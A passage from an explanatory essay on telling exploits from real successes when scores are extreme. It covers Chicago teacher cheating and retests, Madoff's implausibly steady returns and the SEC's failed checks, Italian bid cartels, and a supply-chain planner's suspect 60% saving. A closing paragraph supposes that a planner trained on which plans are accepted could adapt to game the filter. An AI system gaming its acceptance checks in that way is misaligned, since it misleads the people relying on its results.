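This is the most direct evidence from the three fields that an auditor can separate exploits from real successes when both have extreme scores. A rule based on gains alone would have put some of the best teachers under suspicion along with the cheats. The comparison classes also control for two innocent reasons for a lower score on a retest. Pupils may try less hard when the result doesn't matter, and a class with a very high first score was probably a little lucky. Both would also have lowered the retest scores of honest classes with large gains.

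Officials fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to the Chicago Maroon. A later study, *Do the Cheated Ever Prosper?*, found some evidence that pupils whose scores had been altered in middle school were more likely than similar pupils to drop out of high school. The false scores may have harmed these pupils by hiding their need for extra help.

Jacob and Levitt also found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. They warn in particular about rules with a sharp pass mark, since a few altered answers can then turn a fail into a pass. The 4% to 5% base rate therefore applies to Chicago's schools under the rules of the time, and a district that attached higher stakes to its tests should expect more cheating.

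### Madoff's steady returns

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, ran the best-known investment fraud of recent decades, a Ponzi scheme that paid investors with their own money or that of later investors. He claimed to buy shares in large companies and options that limited the losses if prices fell. He said he paid for this protection by selling other options, which gave up part of the gains if prices rose. Anyone with market data could therefore estimate roughly what the strategy should have earned.

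Bernard and Boyle did so after the fraud collapsed, in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns* (2009), and compared their simulation with the returns reported by Fairfield Sentry, a fund that passed its investors' money to Madoff. The last column below is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free interest rate divided by the standard deviation of the returns.

| December 1990 to October 2008 | Average annual return | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
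|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff's reported results | 10.6% | 2.5% | 2.47 |
| The claimed strategy, simulated | 11.7% | 10.7% | 0.66 |
| S&P 500 share index | 9.6% | 14.3% | about 0.35 |

A flag for high returns would have missed Madoff, who reported only one percentage point a year more than the index and less than the simulated strategy. His returns were implausible because they varied so little. Fairfield Sentry reported gains in 198 of 215 months, and its worst month was a loss of 0.64%, according to Sherwood News. If monthly results had followed a bell curve with the simulated strategy's average and spread, about 81 of the 215 months would have been losses.

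The simulation overstated the returns of Madoff's claimed strategy because it priced both kinds of option as if the market expected the same volatility for each. The protective options actually cost more. With realistic prices, the strategy earned about five percentage points a year less, so the reported return was also suspicious, though this took more work to discover.

Bernard and Boyle also calculated that, with plausible figures for share prices and interest rates, no combination of shares and options could have a Sharpe ratio above about 0.31 over a year, barely better than owning the index. They found that the strategy's returns should have had a correlation with the market of at least 0.73, but the reported correlation was 0.3. These limits apply only to the strategy that Madoff described. An extraordinary stock-picker might have exceeded them, but would have had little need for such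 expensive protection against losses.

Adjusting the score for risk made the fraud look better. Bernard and Boyle tried a performance measure that other economists had designed to resist manipulation, and it ranked Fairfield Sentry above both the index and the honest version of the strategy. The measure was built to stop managers from gaming a formula with real trades, but a better formula doesn't help if the trades are invented.

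People in the industry noticed the problem years before the collapse. Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* describes traders and money managers who questioned the consistency of the returns, though not necessarily their size. In an early complaint to the SEC, the US financial regulator, Harry Markopolos compared Madoff's returns with those of a similar product his own firm had sold. That product had earned about two-thirds of the market's return with a third of the risk, and it lost money in months when the market fell. Madoff reported only 3 losing months out of 87, which Markopolos called impossible for Madoff's strategy.

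SEC staff dismissed Markopolos's complaint about Madoff twice before taking up a third version. In all, the agency received six substantive complaints and conducted five probes, according to ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says*. The warnings did lead to reviews, but the reviews failed to uncover his fraud.

Consultants examined two of these reviews for the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). They found that the examiners lacked the expertise to recognise the fraud, left contradictions unresolved, and didn't contact Madoff's clients to check what he said. One team thought it might face legal liability if it contacted the funds that invested with him.

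Above all, the examiners never got trading data from an independent source. The SEC could have compared the trades on clients' statements with clearing houses' records of the shares that firms trade and hold. The consultants later did this for a few days of trading in March 2005 and concluded that the examiners would probably have discovered that the trades were fictitious if they had done the same.

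According to 2006 notes in the SEC's files, Madoff explained the missing evidence of his trades by saying they took place in Europe. An examiner could have tested this by asking for the names of his European trading partners and contacting them. Without that step, the explanation only made the missing evidence harder to check. Bernard and Boyle thought the scheme would probably still have been running in 2009 without the financial crisis.

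### From suspicion to proof

Chicago's officials and the SEC's examiners both had good statistical reasons for suspicion, but only the officials got a second result that the suspect couldn't influence, by retesting students without letting the teacher handle the answer sheets. The SEC relied on documents and explanations from Madoff, so further questioning mostly produced more material from him.

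Procurement has no equally quick check. Engineers can compare a firm's explanation with the price of asphalt, but they only find out whether the firm will keep its promise once the work is under way. Police uncovered the cartels in Turin. Conley and Decarolis then used the convictions to check their statistical tests, which detected seven of the eight cartels. The eighth had rarely coordinated its bids.

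How people got round each rule depended on what they knew about it. Italian bidders knew the formula exactly and could calculate which bids would change its result, whereas the California Department of Transportation doesn't disclose its formula for identifying suspicious bids. Madoff didn't need a formula, because reporting moderate returns with hardly any losses attracted cautious investors and avoided the question of how anyone could make so much money.

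These histories also give a lopsided picture of how well suspicion works. It is well known that Markopolos was right, but there is no comparable record of complaints about steady funds that turned out to be honest. Chicago is the exception, because its officials also retested classes that nobody suspected. An organisation could test its own flag in the same way, by also checking plans it did not flag.

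### Plans without a cheat

Nobody is trying to hide the free route in the supply-chain manufacturer's freight table, so some checks are easier than in a fraud. Asking Madoff about his trades was almost useless, but the manufacturer's software will list every shipment in its plan, and a phone call to the haulier will settle the price. But an honest error leaves no shell companies, recorded calls or confessions, because nobody knows about it.

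The Chicago method would be hard to copy, because it needed thousands of classes taking the same test to show what normal answers look like. The manufacturer could compare its 60% plan with the other 9,999 plans from the search, perhaps by calculating how much of each plan's saving comes from a single route. But all those plans use the same freight table, and an error that affects most of them will look normal.

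The Italian results need the most care when applied to plans, because much of the cost of automatic exclusion arose from firms changing their bids in response to the formula. Discarding the top 1% of an existing list of plans doesn't change the remaining plans, so a company that does this might lose much less than Italian buyers did. But if the company trains the planner on which plans it accepts, the planner can adapt as the bidders did, and the Italian experience becomes more relevant.

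A construction bid also commits the bidder, unlike a plan's score, which is only a forecast. A firm that bids too low has to do the work at a loss, abandon it or persuade the buyer to pay more. The manufacturer could similarly ask the software's supplier to guarantee part of the 60% saving. If the supplier agreed, that would be some evidence that the saving was real, though the Italian buyers also had signed contracts and on average still paid nearly the full reserve price.
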